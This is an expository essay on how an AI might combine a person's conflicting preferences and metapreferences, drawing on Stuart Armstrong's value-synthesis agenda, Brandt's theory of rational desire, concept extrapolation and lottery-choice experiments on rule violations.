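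A stronger metapreference would not have helped her much. With a weight of 0.6 or more, it reduces the liking for bacon to zero in half the orders, but it has no effect in the other half however strong it is, so the average never falls below 0.3. No single metapreference can remove more than half the weight of a value it opposes, and in this example the most she could achieve is a tie. If she also accepted "cravings shouldn't run my life", and each metapreference had a weight of at least 0.6, the liking for bacon would keep its weight only in the third of orders where it preceded both, and its average would fall to 0.2. The result therefore depends on whether the AI records her attitude as one statement or two.

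The result also depends on whether the AI reads a statement as being about a value or about the goal behind it. Few people who say something like "short-term values are less important" have either reading in mind. Armstrong treats the statement as unendorsing her liking for bacon. If the AI instead took her to mean that bacon itself should count for less, and recorded an endorsement of −1 for the bacon goal, the full 0.4 would be subtracted, because orders don't affect goals. Bacon would end at 0.2, and slimness would outweigh it.

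The rule can also add weight, as with the man who doesn't enjoy opera but wishes he did. If "I enjoy opera" has a weight of 0, and the wish has a weight of 0.4 and fully endorses it, the enjoyment gets 0.4 in half the orders and 0 in the rest, or 0.2 on average. The formula thus treats his wish to enjoy opera as a weak enjoyment of it, although he doesn't enjoy it at all. This gives the AI some reason to take him to operas that will bore him, though he may learn to like them that way.

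Two values can also oppose each other. Suppose a person accepts egoism and utilitarianism at 0.5 each, and each principle fully unendorses the other. When egoism comes first, it keeps its 0.5 and utilitarianism falls to 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. When utilitarianism comes first, the reverse happens. Averaged over the two orders, each ends at 0.25. The procedure produces an answer despite the circle, but the metapreferences haven't broken the tie. If egoism had started at 0.6 and utilitarianism at 0.4, they would have ended at 0.4 and 0.2, so egoism would have gone from one and a half times utilitarianism's weight to twice its weight.

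Halving both weights leaves the two principles equally strong relative to each other, but weakens them relative to anything else the person wants. Suppose she also likes bacon, with a weight of 0.4, and none of her other values oppose this. Her liking for bacon started below both principles and now ranks above both, only because the conflict between them reduced their weights. Someone who had thought hard about two moral theories and found them incompatible would not expect that to be a reason to eat more bacon.

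### Partial preferences and short questions

The 2019 agenda begins a step earlier, with what the AI should count as a preference. Armstrong had co-written a proof that nobody can infer both a person's preferences and her degree of rationality from her behaviour alone. If a diner eats a dessert, she may have wanted it and acted rationally, or wanted to refuse it and acted irrationally. An observer has to assume something about her rationality to choose between these explanations.

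Armstrong assumes that preferences are in the small models of the world that people use when they think about what to do. His example in the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) is someone going to the cinema who would like to bring a friend. Her mental model contains the film, herself, and the friend's presence or absence. She judges the version with the friend to be better, and nearly everything else in the universe could change without affecting that judgment. Armstrong calls this a *partial preference*. It covers only a small part of the world and is only one of the many things she wants. When people knowingly lie about such judgments, what they say differs from what they are modelling, and Armstrong wants the AI to use the model.

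People are not thinking about most of these models at any given moment, so the AI has to find out what a person would think if asked. The agenda limits it to short hypothetical questions, because questions can create preferences as well as reveal them. The AI may say "Imagine that you and your family are in space", but it may not present a long scenario that might talk her into something. If it accepted the conditional metapreference "if a long theory convinces me, I want to believe it" without restriction, it could get around this limit by presenting the long theory. The agenda therefore admits a conditional metapreference only if a small amount of information, unlikely to manipulate her, would satisfy its condition.

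The AI then groups similar partial preferences, partly by their connotations, and extends each group into a preference that covers all situations. Someone's fear of being mugged in a particular alley might become a general aversion to violence and theft. The AI combines these preferences by weighting them and adding them up. Armstrong expects addition to deal with most contradictions, because people's wants are rarely exact opposites. An altruist with murderous tendencies, for example, could do charity work and play aggressive online games.

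Armstrong thinks a sum may be the wrong way to combine preferences about what kind of person to be. *A theory of human values* (2019) proposes a smooth minimum, which depends mostly on the least satisfied preference. Suppose the musician with small children could arrange her life so that her career satisfied her at 0.9 and her family life at 0.1, or so that each reached 0.5. With equal weights, a sum gives both arrangements the same total, while an ordinary minimum gives the first 0.1 and the second 0.5. A smooth minimum also favours the second. Armstrong suggests asking people which of their preferences they want combined in each way. If the musician said she would rather be outstanding at one thing, her preferences about career and family would be summed.

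### Metapreferences in levels

A commenter on the 2018 proposal suggested sorting values into levels, with each level endorsing or unendorsing only the one below. The 2019 agenda similarly arranges metapreferences so that each refers only to preferences below it. Working from the top down, the AI first combines the metapreferences, then uses the result to raise or lower the weights of the preferences underneath.

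In the bacon lover's case, with the same weights, endorsements and additive adjustment, her metapreference is now above her liking for bacon, so the procedure always applies it first. Her liking for bacon falls to 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and slimness keeps its 0.3, so slimness now outweighs bacon. Her preferences and metapreference haven't changed, so the verdict depends on whether the procedure is designed to average over all orders or to put metapreferences first.

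It is a separate question whether she notices. Armstrong's bacon lover could also indulge only some of the time, and intermediate plans may satisfy both goals quite well. Suppose that eating bacon only on Sundays would score 0.5 on the bacon goal and 0.9 on slimness. The totals are then:

| | Weight of bacon | Weight of slimness | Always bacon | Sundays only | Never bacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
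| No metapreference | 0.6 | 0.3 | **0.60** | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Average over all orders | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.40 | **0.47** | 0.30 |
| Metapreference always first | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.20 | **0.37** | 0.30 |

Both ways of using the metapreference now lead to bacon only on Sundays, while ignoring it leads to bacon every day. So when a good compromise exists, whether her metapreference counts at all can matter more than the exact rule for counting it. The two rules disagree when she has to choose one thing or the other, as the smoker must with tonight's cigarette.

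In a case like this one, levels seem more reasonable. The metapreference is about how much the liking for bacon should count, but not the reverse. Armstrong averaged over orders to handle circles, and where there is no circle, it is hard to see why the liking for bacon should escape the metapreference in half the orders. But someone has to sort the values into levels, and some are hard to place. Armstrong's example "all human enhancements are fine" sounds like a first-order opinion about surgery, yet he also treats it as a metapreference, because it unendorses the wish to avoid liposuction.

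Levels also give a metapreference an advantage that Watson would have questioned, since it can reduce the weight of a first-order preference, which cannot reduce its weight in return. The advantage is limited because the metapreference's own weight still determines how large an effect it can have. The agenda says that higher levels need not dominate lower ones. For example, a vague desire to meet some formal standard of behaviour need not overrule a strong love for a particular person, or empathy for an enemy.

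Huck Finn's case is similar to that last example. Suppose his sympathy for Jim has a weight of 0.7 and his sense that he must report Jim has a weight of 0.5. If his wish to feel less sympathy has a weight of 0.1, the levelled rule lowers sympathy to 0.6, and an AI acting for Huck would not turn Jim in. If the wish has a weight of 0.3, sympathy falls to 0.4 and the AI would turn him in. Averaging over orders would have left sympathy at 0.55, which is still enough to protect Jim. The levelled rule helps the bacon lover keep to her diet but is worse for Jim, because it gives all metapreferences more influence, including bad ones.

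Armstrong's procedure is supposed to remove preferences that rest on factual mistakes, but he accepts that if someone is bigoted or selfish, the resulting utility function will be too. In the comments on *A theory of human values*, Wei Dai objects that many people have "seemingly terrible meta-preferences" and that Armstrong's scheme would let these determine what such people finally want. Armstrong replies that he would then give more weight to the preferences than to the metapreferences. That would protect Jim only if somebody recognised that Huck's metapreference was terrible, and Huck himself doesn't think it is. Armstrong says he is working on the narrower problem of metapreferences that people hold confidently but out of ignorance. An AI could perhaps detect these without a moral view of its own.

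*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the plan to an imaginary robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins. The robot's preference for a cube being in the right bin rather than the wrong one has a weight of 20, and its matching preference about eggs has a weight of 17. It also has a metapreference, with a weight of 1, that its preferences about the two kinds of object should be symmetrical. This metapreference moves the weights to 19 and 18. It would have made them equal if its own weight had been 1.5.

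The robot's other metapreference, with a weight of 2, is that only preferences involving the bins should matter. Two of its preferences, with weights of 2 and 1, concern the conveyor belt that carries objects through the room. Together, these produced odd results. The robot lost 4.44 units of utility when a cube left the room on the belt, and an egg could be worth more on some parts of the belt than on the floor for no sensible reason. The metapreference removes these oddities by reducing both weights to zero. It can remove a penalty of 4.44 with a weight of only 2 because it acts on the weights of the preferences, not on the utilities they produce.

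Here the metapreference seems to do what its supporters hope, which is to remove something the robot itself would call a mistake. But in the same model, strange objects start to arrive on the belt, some of them alive and some floating, and the robot can press a button to stop them. A robot that cares only about bins has no reason to press it, since it can ignore the objects. A cautious robot that still has preferences about the belt might press it, because some of the objects might count as cubes and it would lose utility when they left the room. The metapreference for tidiness therefore removed untidy preferences that would have given the robot a reason for caution in a situation it had never considered.

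### Preferences about the procedure

Some metapreferences are about how to combine preferences. Philosophers might want higher-order metapreferences to count for more, or want the result to be simple. In the 2018 proposal, a person can endorse or unendorse an entire method of combining preferences. The AI runs each method separately and adds up the goals they recommend, with each method's goals weighted by the person's endorsement of that method.

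The sorting robot, for example, sometimes answers with different strength when a question is reworded. It wants the procedure to subtract a preference's standard deviation, a measure of this variation, from the preference's weight. The AI computes one utility function in the standard way and another with the subtraction, then blends them. The blend depends on w, how strongly the robot holds this metapreference, and d, a default weight for the standard method. For the robot's other metapreferences, only their weights relative to each other and to its first-order preferences matter. Here the result also depends on d, which is not one of the robot's preferences.

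The same blend could decide the bacon case. Suppose the AI averages over orders by default, which gives 0.4 × bacon + 0.3 × slimness, and the bacon lover thinks metapreferences should always come first, which gives 0.2 × bacon + 0.3 × slimness. If the default has weight d and her opinion has weight w, bacon's weight after blending is proportional to 0.4d + 0.2w and slimness's is proportional to 0.3d + 0.3w, so slimness wins if w is greater than d. She can overrule the designer's method only if her opinion about methods is stronger than d, which the designer picked. If the designer had made levels the default, someone with the opposite opinion would face the same obstacle.

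Armstrong doubts that many people have strong opinions of this kind. If someone does, he would bet that it is mostly because the method favours something else the person wants. That seems likely for the bacon lover. If she knew that one method would give her bacon and the other a diet, she would probably pick the method that gave the result she wanted, and that preference would then count twice.

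The 2019 agenda lets such metapreferences change how the AI combines preferences, but not dictate the form of the result. For example, it allows "simple preferences should get extra weight" but not "the final utility function should be simple". The AI first uses the standard method to combine the person's views about methods, then uses the resulting method to combine everything at lower levels. Armstrong compares this starting design to a racing car that begins with four wheels, a cockpit and a motor, which he hopes will put the AI on the right path even if it later changes nearly everything. In *A theory of human values* he calls his own choices "deliberate and somewhat arbitrary", including how much weight a metapreference needs before it seriously changes the method.

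*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* is sympathetic to the project but doubts that these upper levels will help. People often make statements about how to reason that would be disastrous if an AI acted on them, so its author trusts the system less with each extra step of reasoning about reasoning. Someone who says that consistency matters above everything may never have considered what she would have to give up for it. The agenda works from the top down, so such an error would affect every preference underneath. The critique also objects that the agenda consists largely of hand-designed parts, when large models with few such parts eventually worked better in fields such as image recognition. But a larger model would still need a way to decide how much the bacon lover's metapreference counts, and a decision hidden inside the model would be harder to inspect than a choice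 between two formulas.

### Adequate rather than elegant

Armstrong aims for a result that is complete and *adequate*, and he does not claim that his procedure finds a person's one true utility function. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* sets two conditions for adequacy. The result must not lead to disaster by the person's current values, and any strong value or metapreference must strongly influence it unless her other values weigh strongly against that. He thinks earlier attempts failed because people tried to do the job too well. Some produced complete theories that ignore most of what people value, such as the view that only pleasure matters. Others studied a tiny part of the problem thoroughly, as in the many papers about whether to divert a runaway trolley.

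His main reason is that an elegant utility function may leave out something valuable. In the interview with the Future of Life Institute, he says this seems to him a much greater risk than ending up with a messy one. Preferences are easy to make consistent if most of them can be discarded. A person who wants friendship, rich food, honesty and a slim figure can become consistent by giving up three of them. He also thinks there is no single correct synthesis, since even philosophers have metapreferences that contradict one another, and people may come to want different things depending on the order in which they hear the facts.

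There is also a mathematical reason, which is that two preferences have no built-in correct rate of exchange. The only general test of a compromise is *Pareto optimality*, which requires that no alternative satisfies one preference better without satisfying another worse. Eating bacon always, never or only on Sundays can all pass that test, and so can the result of maximising any weighted sum of the preferences with positive weights. The test therefore can't show that 0.4 is a better weight for bacon than 0.2.

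Adequacy doesn't determine which of those weights to use either. Her metapreference reduces the weight of her liking for bacon by a third under one rule and by two thirds under the other, and both could count as a strong influence. This probably wouldn't trouble Armstrong, who expects different versions of the procedure to give different acceptable results, and thinks the whole approach would have failed if a small change to the procedure led to disaster. That attitude is reasonable for someone choosing breakfast, but if she had a heart condition and her doctor had told her that bacon could kill her, only one of the two verdicts might be acceptable.

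Ideally, the first condition, the ban on disasters, would then exclude the other. Her own preferences provide part of the protection. If she strongly wants to stay alive, that preference enters the sum and shifts the result away from anything likely to kill her, but only in proportion to its weight, which is one of the numbers the procedure has to get right. An independent check would need its own definition of a disaster for her, and Armstrong acknowledges that a full definition of a terrible outcome could itself serve as a utility function.

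## What can connotations and underlying motives settle?

Armstrong's formulas weigh each value as a person states it. But some conflicts disappear once the person works out what a value stands for. The bacon lover may want to be slim only for her health. If her doctor tells her that a daily walk would do her as much good as losing weight, she can take the walk and keep eating bacon, without deciding whether being slim matters more. Armstrong looks for solutions like this in the connotations of the words people use and in the motives behind what they want.

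### What "natural" stands for

Armstrong calls the concepts that normally accompany a given concept in a person's experience its *web of connotations*. His example in the 2019 agenda is "natural". People who praise natural products usually assume that they are healthy, traditional and non-polluting, although the word means none of these things. As long as the three qualities go together, it doesn't matter which of them a shopper cares about, because she gets all three by buying natural food. When they don't, an AI acting for her can look for those qualities directly, whether or not a product is natural.

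Suppose a shopper gives natural food a weight of 0.6, and her supermarket starts selling a genetically modified potato. It has more vitamins than the ordinary potato and needs less pesticide, but it isn't traditional. If the AI treats "natural" as a single property, the new potato gets none of the 0.6. Suppose instead that the weight divides into 0.3 for health, 0.2 for low pollution and 0.1 for tradition, and that each potato gets the full weight for the properties on which it does better. The modified potato then wins by 0.5 to 0.1. If tradition accounts for 0.4 and the other two for 0.1 each, the ordinary potato wins by 0.4 to 0.2.

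The AI can't find the right division in her past shopping. If every food she ever considered had the three properties to the same degree, x, its score was

0.3x + 0.2x + 0.1x = 0.6x.

Any other three weights that add up to 0.6 would have produced the same score and the same purchases. So the AI has to ask her something new, such as whether she would eat the modified potato and whether she would eat an identical one produced by selective breeding. Armstrong expects selective breeding to satisfy some people who object to artificial genetic modification, but not others. A shopper who accepts only the bred potato probably dislikes the laboratory technique, while one who refuses both may distrust any attempt to redesign food plants.

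These questions are about potatoes, and for many shoppers the answers will be enough. But a web of connotations also contains things that a person doesn't value. A shopper may have found that natural food is expensive and comes in brown paper, and an AI that went only by what accompanies "natural" would list the packaging, along with the vitamins, as something she values. She may even buy more of anything that comes in brown paper. She would probably say that the packaging shouldn't count, which is a metapreference because it is about which influences on her choices to treat as reasons. Tradition is harder to classify, because one shopper may cherish her family's recipes while another is embarrassed to find that most of her objections to new foods were habit.

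Some people also value naturalness itself. Someone might prefer a potato that nobody designed to a synthetic one that is healthy and clean and that families have cooked for generations. She means more by "natural" than those three connotations, and she would lose something if the AI dropped the word.

Dropping a word without loss is most plausible when a dispute is merely verbal. *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside* discusses the argument over whether a tree that falls in a deserted forest makes a sound, and accepts the standard view that the argument is really about the definition of "sound". The same essay describes a factory where workers sort blue eggs, or "bleggs", from red cubes, or "rubes", because bleggs contain vanadium ore. Armstrong, in *"Generalised" models*, adds an object that is harder to classify, a red, dark, furry egg with vanadium in it. A worker who knows that the factory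 wants vanadium can put this object with the bleggs without deciding whether it really is one, but the shopper has no manager who can tell her what she was sorting for.

### Keeping the end and dropping the means

Armstrong suggests in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* that people rarely want to be slim for its own sake. They expect slimness to make them healthier or happier, raise their status, or strengthen their self-discipline. His AI would compare how a person reacts to becoming slim with how she reacts to getting what she hoped slimness would bring. It could even consider impossible futures in which she miraculously becomes slim without getting healthier, or healthier without getting slim. If only the health pleases her, the AI would give health a high weight and slimness a low one.

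The agenda treats romance the same way. Suppose a woman wants to date a particular man because she thinks it would make her happy and respected. If she is deluded about this, the AI keeps happiness and respect among her preferences but steers her away from him.

An example from Hubin shows why this is ordinary good advice. A friend who knows little about finance wants only to make as much money as possible, and believes Megamotors is a good investment. If her adviser knows the shares will crash, it would be perverse to recommend them because the friend believes in them. The friend asked how to make money, and Megamotors was only her idea of how to do it. The adviser can correct her without consulting a metapreference or deciding whether wealth is worth having.

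Most people are less single-minded than this investor. If someone wants to be slim for both health and status, a crash diet may improve her status but damage her health, so her motives conflict as badly as the desires for bacon and slimness did. A motive can also stop explaining the desire it once produced. If the woman dates the man for happiness and respect and then comes to love him, an AI that still treated him as a means would tell her to leave as soon as it found someone who would make her slightly happier. Armstrong's impossible futures might reveal the change, because she would no longer be content with happiness and respect without him.

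Armstrong's procedure also makes some adjustments that only appear to correct a mistake. He imagines a man who sees himself as disciplined and has committed himself to slimming. The AI predicts that the man will find the diet unpleasant, soon give up, and then come to see himself as someone who accepts his foibles. It therefore gives slimness a low weight now. The man is wrong about his stamina, but he may be right about what slimness would do for him, and if so, he still has his original reason for wanting it. An AI could just as well use its prediction to help him keep to the diet. Whether it should side with the disciplined man or the relaxed one he will become depends on which of his attitudes should count, and facts about dieting can't settle that.

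### Where a passion came from

Betty feels passionately about a cause, such as saving a local marsh from drainage. Her passion comes from wanting to impress her friend Beatrice and fit in with her other friends, and she would reject it if she knew this. Her case resembles the investor's, since in both a woman learns a fact and gives something up. Whether the two cases are the same depends on what Betty wanted.

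If Betty is campaigning to win Beatrice's admiration, the news that Beatrice finds campaigners tiresome should stop her, just as news of the crash should stop the investor. But the wish to impress Beatrice may only have started the passion, and Betty might now carry on even if Beatrice emigrated. In that case, she has learned only about her own past. The herons still nest in the marsh, drainage would still drive them out, and her campaign is as likely to prevent it as before, so campaigning is still a means to what she wants.

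If Betty rejects her passion anyway, it is because she doesn't want convictions she acquired in this way. That is a metapreference, and another woman with the same history might lack it. That woman might laugh and feel grateful to Beatrice for getting her out to the marsh. She and Betty would know the same facts and draw opposite conclusions, so a friend who explains to Betty where her passion came from hasn't yet told her what to do about it.

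A discreditable origin can be a good reason to re-examine a belief or value. If Betty believed the marsh was important only because people she admired believed it, she has lost her evidence and ought to read a survey of the wildlife. Once she has read it, the origin of her belief adds little. A man may have become honest because he was afraid of his father, but honesty is no worse for that. People love their home towns because they happened to grow up there, which is no evidence that those towns are better than others. Someone who discarded every value with such a history would have few left, and she might also have to discard her dislike of borrowed convictions if she adopted it to impress someone.

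People can also use explanations of where a value came from against either side of a conflict. Someone could have told Huck Finn that his lessons about property served the people who owned slaves, and he might then have trusted his conscience less. His neighbours could have replied that he pitied Jim only because the two had spent so long together on a raft. Both explanations are true, and Huck would still have had to decide which of them, if either, discredited the value it explained.

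### Brandt's test

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a way to criticise desires without deciding which origins are respectable. A person repeatedly pictures the facts relevant to a desire, as vividly as possible and at suitable times. Brandt counts the desire as irrational if it would fade under this treatment and as rational if it wouldn't. He calls the treatment *cognitive psychotherapy*. In *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Sennett considers the name misleading because Brandt took only some elements from actual therapies. He left out the therapist's prestige, reward and punishment, induced relaxation and all evaluative language, so that only facts and logic could change the desire.

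According to Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, a person undergoing the treatment draws on the science of her day, publicly accessible evidence and the principles of logic, and has to picture every item of this information that could have a specific effect on her desires. Adrian Piper explains in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that Brandt calls a desire objectively rational if it takes account of all the relevant available information, and subjectively rational if it takes account of what the person's own evidence supports.

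Brandt applies the test to *intrinsic* desires, which remain when a person sets aside all thought of consequences, so the test goes further than advice about shares. According to Piper's chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, much of what it should undo consists of idiosyncratic associations from childhood. For example, a man who was bitten by a dog when he was four may dislike all dogs, and he might lose the aversion by repeatedly picturing how his neighbours' dogs actually behave.

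Betty's case then depends on an experiment. She pictures how her passion began, along with the marsh, the herons and the drains, and sees whether the passion survives. This has an advantage over debunking, because nobody has to judge whether wanting to impress Beatrice is a bad way to acquire a cause.

But a fact can change a desire without being a reason against it. A guest who vividly pictures what happens to food in the stomach may lose her appetite for a dinner with friends, but it wasn't irrational to want the dinner. Brandt could answer that the dinner table is not a suitable place to picture digestion. He would then have to explain what makes a time or place suitable, and he could hardly do so without deciding which effects on her desires are legitimate.

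Brandt accepts that people learn some desires so firmly early in life that no exposure to facts would extinguish them, and he counts these desires as rational. Sennett objects that, by this test, a compulsive eater who fully understands the danger could have a rational desire to overeat, and an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing family, job and friends could have a rational desire to drink. He suggests we might call a desire irrational if the facts would weaken it, rational if they would create or strengthen it, and neither if they would have no effect. This avoids calling the alcoholic's desire rational, but it doesn't give the alcoholic a reason to resist it.

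Piper objects that Brandt has separated psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational desires from irrational ones. Whichever description is right, the test examines desires one at a time, so it can leave a conflict unresolved. The smoker's craving and the wish to be rid of it may both survive seeing photographs of diseased lungs. The musician's love of touring and her love of her children should both pass easily. If only one of the conflicting desires passes, the person still has to want the more stubborn one to win, and the alcoholic may reasonably not want that.

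### Descriptions that create the preference

In Armstrong's liposuction example, a woman's opinion of the operation depends on whether she first hears it called cheating or optimising. The example shows why Brandt wanted to keep evaluative language out. "Cheating" suggests dishonesty, while "optimising" suggests sensible planning. If the AI described the operation as cheating and then asked what she had against it, she would say that it was cheating. The AI could then record honest effort as her underlying value, even though its own question had introduced that value. The shopper, by contrast, already associated "natural" with health before anyone asked her about potatoes.

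Familiar subjects are open to the same influence. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong says that a storyteller can make almost any behaviour seem desirable or undesirable on grounds of equality by presenting it in the right way.

Neutral wording helps only partly. One description might mention that a surgeon pushes a metal tube under the skin and sucks out the fat, and another that the patient's old jeans will fit again. Both can be true and neither contains an evaluative word, but they will probably get different reactions. Armstrong's averaging over possible futures doesn't remove the difficulty. If the woman would give her objection a weight of 0.8 after the first description and 0 after the second, and the two are equally likely, the AI uses 0.4, a weight she would give it in neither future. She could help by saying that she doesn't want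 to judge operations by whether they are lazy, but that would be a metapreference, and she might have said something else if the AI had asked about shortcuts.

A false belief can create a similar choice, even when everyone agrees on the facts. Armstrong imagines someone who is convinced that humans have souls and pigs don't, and who concludes that people may eat pigs but must not defile the human body with liposuction. When she discovers that there are no souls, she can repair her values in at least three ways:

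| What takes the place of the soul | Eating pigs | Liposuction |
|---|---|---|
| A mind capable of complex thought and suffering | Wrong | Left open |
| Nothing, so nobody can "defile" a body | Left open | Fine |
| What is natural and traditional | Fine | Wrong |

The investor could give up Megamotors and still know what she wanted, because her false belief only connected a means to an end. The believer's values rested on her false belief, so it is unclear what she should fall back on without it. The 2019 agenda would turn a preference based on a factual error into a conditional one, so that "trees can think, so…" becomes "if trees could think, then…". The believer may well agree that eating pigs would be fine if only humans had souls, but that gives her no guidance about actual pigs.

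Armstrong says people often choose the third repair in real life, keeping the value and changing the justification. He suspects this version is incoherent too, but thinks people can easily find coherent, if arbitrary, reasons for the same two verdicts. The repair also depends on the word "natural". If the AI breaks the word down as it did for the shopper, bacon does badly on health and pig farming on pollution, which leaves only tradition.

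His AI would work out how the believer wants to update her values. She might want to protect whatever made souls seem important, which could lead her to spare pigs, or she might want to change her life as little as possible. Both are metapreferences about how to revise a value, and neither came from learning the truth about souls.

### When the concepts themselves break down

Armstrong later treated such cases as part of a more general problem. He calls it *model splintering* when the concepts behind a goal break down in a new situation, and *concept extrapolation* when someone extends them to that situation. Sometimes a concept has only one plausible successor. Energy meant something slightly different before the theory of relativity, but there was only one good way to extend it. Temperature has at least two successors, as he explains in the AXRP interview. One is the physicist's quantity,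 which relates energy to entropy. Another is the feeling of being hot or cold, which is presumably what someone who asks for a warm room cares about.

Armstrong and his colleagues studied the problem with pictures of faces. Every smiling face had the word "happy" written on it, and every unsmiling one had the word "sad". An AI could learn to sort these pictures equally well by the faces or by the words. When it is shown smiling faces marked "sad", it has to detect that the two features no longer match and propose more than one way to sort the new pictures.

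Armstrong points out that even the idea that there are two features is a human judgment. In a simpler set of images, each shows either a zero above a zero or a one above a one. People see an upper digit and a lower digit, but an AI could sort the images just as well by the upper left curve of the zero, or by hundreds of other details. Which details are useful depends on which images the AI gets next. If many show a zero above a one, it needs to distinguish the upper digit from the lower. If they combine half of one digit with half of another, it needs different features. The modified potato happened to separate health from tradition, but the shopper's concept of "natural" could also divide in ways nobody has listed. Armstrong therefore thinks that choosing the right extension is often easier than getting it onto the list of candidates.

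Having the right candidates may not be enough. In the slides of *"Generalised" models*, Armstrong describes a Croatian communist in the 1980s who is also a Yugoslav nationalist. While Yugoslavia was under communist rule, he could be all of these at once. Within a few years Croatia had left Yugoslavia, and he had to choose. Armstrong calls such preferences strong but underdefined. The man may have valued each loyalty for its own sake, with no deeper motive to decide between them. While the country held together, he also had no reason to form a metapreference about which should come first.

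People who look back on a successful extension of a principle can easily overlook how open the choice was. Armstrong's favourite example is the statement that all men are created equal. He sees a fairly straight line from it to votes for women, although the people who wrote it intended nothing of the kind. Many of their contemporaries would have called votes for women a corruption of the principle, and the people who now call the extension a success already accept the extended version.

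An AI can sometimes avoid the choice by partly satisfying several extensions. Armstrong suggests adding logarithms, which makes further gains on any one extension count for less. Like the smooth minimum in the musician's case, this favours a balance over an extreme. The shopper might get modified potatoes on weekdays and her grandmother's variety on Sundays. Armstrong is optimistic about such mixtures. He says that most people have no definite view about how many lives the Mona Lisa is worth, but that hardly any of the answers they might give would lead to a world without art or without people.

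Mixtures fail when two extensions are exact opposites. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, presses Armstrong on this with an odd example. Suppose Filan wants a high bank balance. He might want it high always, or only until the Bitcoin blockchain, a constantly growing record of transactions, reaches a certain length, and low from then on. Both interpretations fit everything he has wanted so far. Once the blockchain reaches that length, averaging the two would leave him indifferent to his balance.

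Armstrong replies that strange extensions mostly cancel out, because for every one in which a value suddenly reverses there is another in which it suddenly doubles. He also appeals to metapreferences, since people would say, if asked, that they don't want their values to reverse when the blockchain gets longer. Failing that, a programmer could write in a rule against sudden reversals. He compares this to telling a filter that articles in the form of lists are likely to be clickbait, which is a value judgment the programmer may not notice making. Almost everyone agrees about the blockchain, so it makes little difference whether the rule comes from Filan or from the programmer. But shoppers disagree about whether tradition was part of what they wanted from natural food, and a programmer who settled that in advance would be deciding for them which potatoes to buy.

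## What do people do when shown that their preferences conflict?

Huck, Betty and the craving smoker are fictional, so nobody can check what they would do if shown their conflicts. Economists have put real people in a similar position, usually using choices between lotteries. They ask a person which general rules she wants her choices to follow, let her make choices that may break one, and show her any conflict. Her wish to follow a rule counts as a metapreference because it concerns how her preferences should fit together.

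### Wanting a rule and breaking it

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, which rules they wanted their choices to follow. One rule was transitivity: if you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C. The options were lotteries, not yet shown to the participants, with prizes of up to $30. If a participant accepted the rule, the experimenters could choose A over C for her without asking. If she declined it, she would make that choice herself. Any of her decisions might determine her payment, so she had a reason to answer carefully.

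About 85 percent of participants accepted each of the six standard rules. To check whether people would accept any rule they were shown, the experimenters also offered the opposite of each one. Under the opposite of transitivity, for example, a person who chose A over B and B over C must choose C over A. Only about 10 percent accepted these opposite rules.

Participants then made 33 lottery choices. The experimenters had taken many of these from earlier studies because people tend to break the rules when making them. Accepting a rule made no clear difference to whether people followed it. They broke accepted rules 30 percent of the time and declined rules 24 percent of the time, a gap that could easily be due to chance. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for 237 people in Bonn, who broke 41 percent of the rules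 they had accepted and 39 percent of those they had declined. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reports figures of 18 and 19 percent from an online experiment with 451 Americans.

Metapreferences of this kind therefore seem to have little influence on choices until somebody points out a conflict. The participants' inconsistency is partly understandable, because the lottery choices came in a random order and two choices that together broke a rule could be many screens apart, which made the conflict hard to notice.

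### Which side gives way

In the last stage of the Ohio experiment, participants saw each rule they had accepted next to the choices that broke it. One screen concerned three lotteries. Black offered a 20 percent chance of $10, grey a 40 percent chance of $6, and white a 20 percent chance of $7. The participant had picked black when all three were available, but grey when only black and grey were. White is a worse version of black, and perhaps made black look good by comparison. But she had accepted a rule that anyone who picks black from the three should pick it from the two. She could change either choice, drop the rule, or leave everything as it was.

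Participants faced 468 conflicts like this one. They changed their lottery choices to fit the rule in 47 percent of them, dropped the rule in 13 percent, and left the conflict standing in 37 percent. In the remaining few they did both, or made new choices that still broke the rule. The results varied a great deal from rule to rule:

| Rule | Accepted the rule | Changed the choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
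|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Consistency*: having chosen A over B, choose it again | 85% | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| *Irrelevant alternatives*: if A is your choice from three, choose it from two of them | 83% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| *Transitivity*: A over B and B over C means A over C | 83% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| *Branch independence*: replacing a part that two lotteries share should not change your choice | 82% | 55% | 0% | 41% |
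| *Independence*: mixing A and B with the same third lottery should not change your choice | 83% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| *Dominance*: choose the lottery with the better chances of large prizes | 90% | 29% | 21% | 49% |

The last three rules all involve combining lotteries, and people may not have understood why their choices broke them. Dominance was the most popular rule, yet participants left almost half of its violations alone. Some were probably also tired, and may have left conflicts alone for that reason rather than because they were content with them. In a version of the experiment that charged participants $1 to make their own choice instead of using a rule, they left 33 percent of conflicts unresolved the first time they could revise their choices under a given rule, and 65 percent the last time.

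In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) tried a gentler approach than asking people to accept a rule in the abstract. They had 596 Cornell students make hypothetical choices about their retirement income, often presenting the same choice in two forms. One form might describe a gamble stage by stage, while the other gave only the overall chances. If a student's answers differed, the experimenters showed her both and asked whether it made sense to choose the same thing each time.

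Of these students, 237 came to a second session two to four weeks later. They revised their answers in 46 percent of the cases where the answers were inconsistent. Given the same opportunity when their answers were already consistent, they took it only 1.9 percent of the time, so they weren't just changing answers because they were asked again. By the end of the second session, the share of possible inconsistencies that occurred had fallen from 22.4 to 8.4 percent. Cycles, the pattern that makes a person vulnerable to a money pump, had fallen from 38.1 to 5.3 percent.

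The one exception was a rule that, roughly, people should ignore what might have happened but didn't. The students kept breaking it. They had as many chances to reconsider these answers as the others, so it's plausible that they disagreed with the rule.

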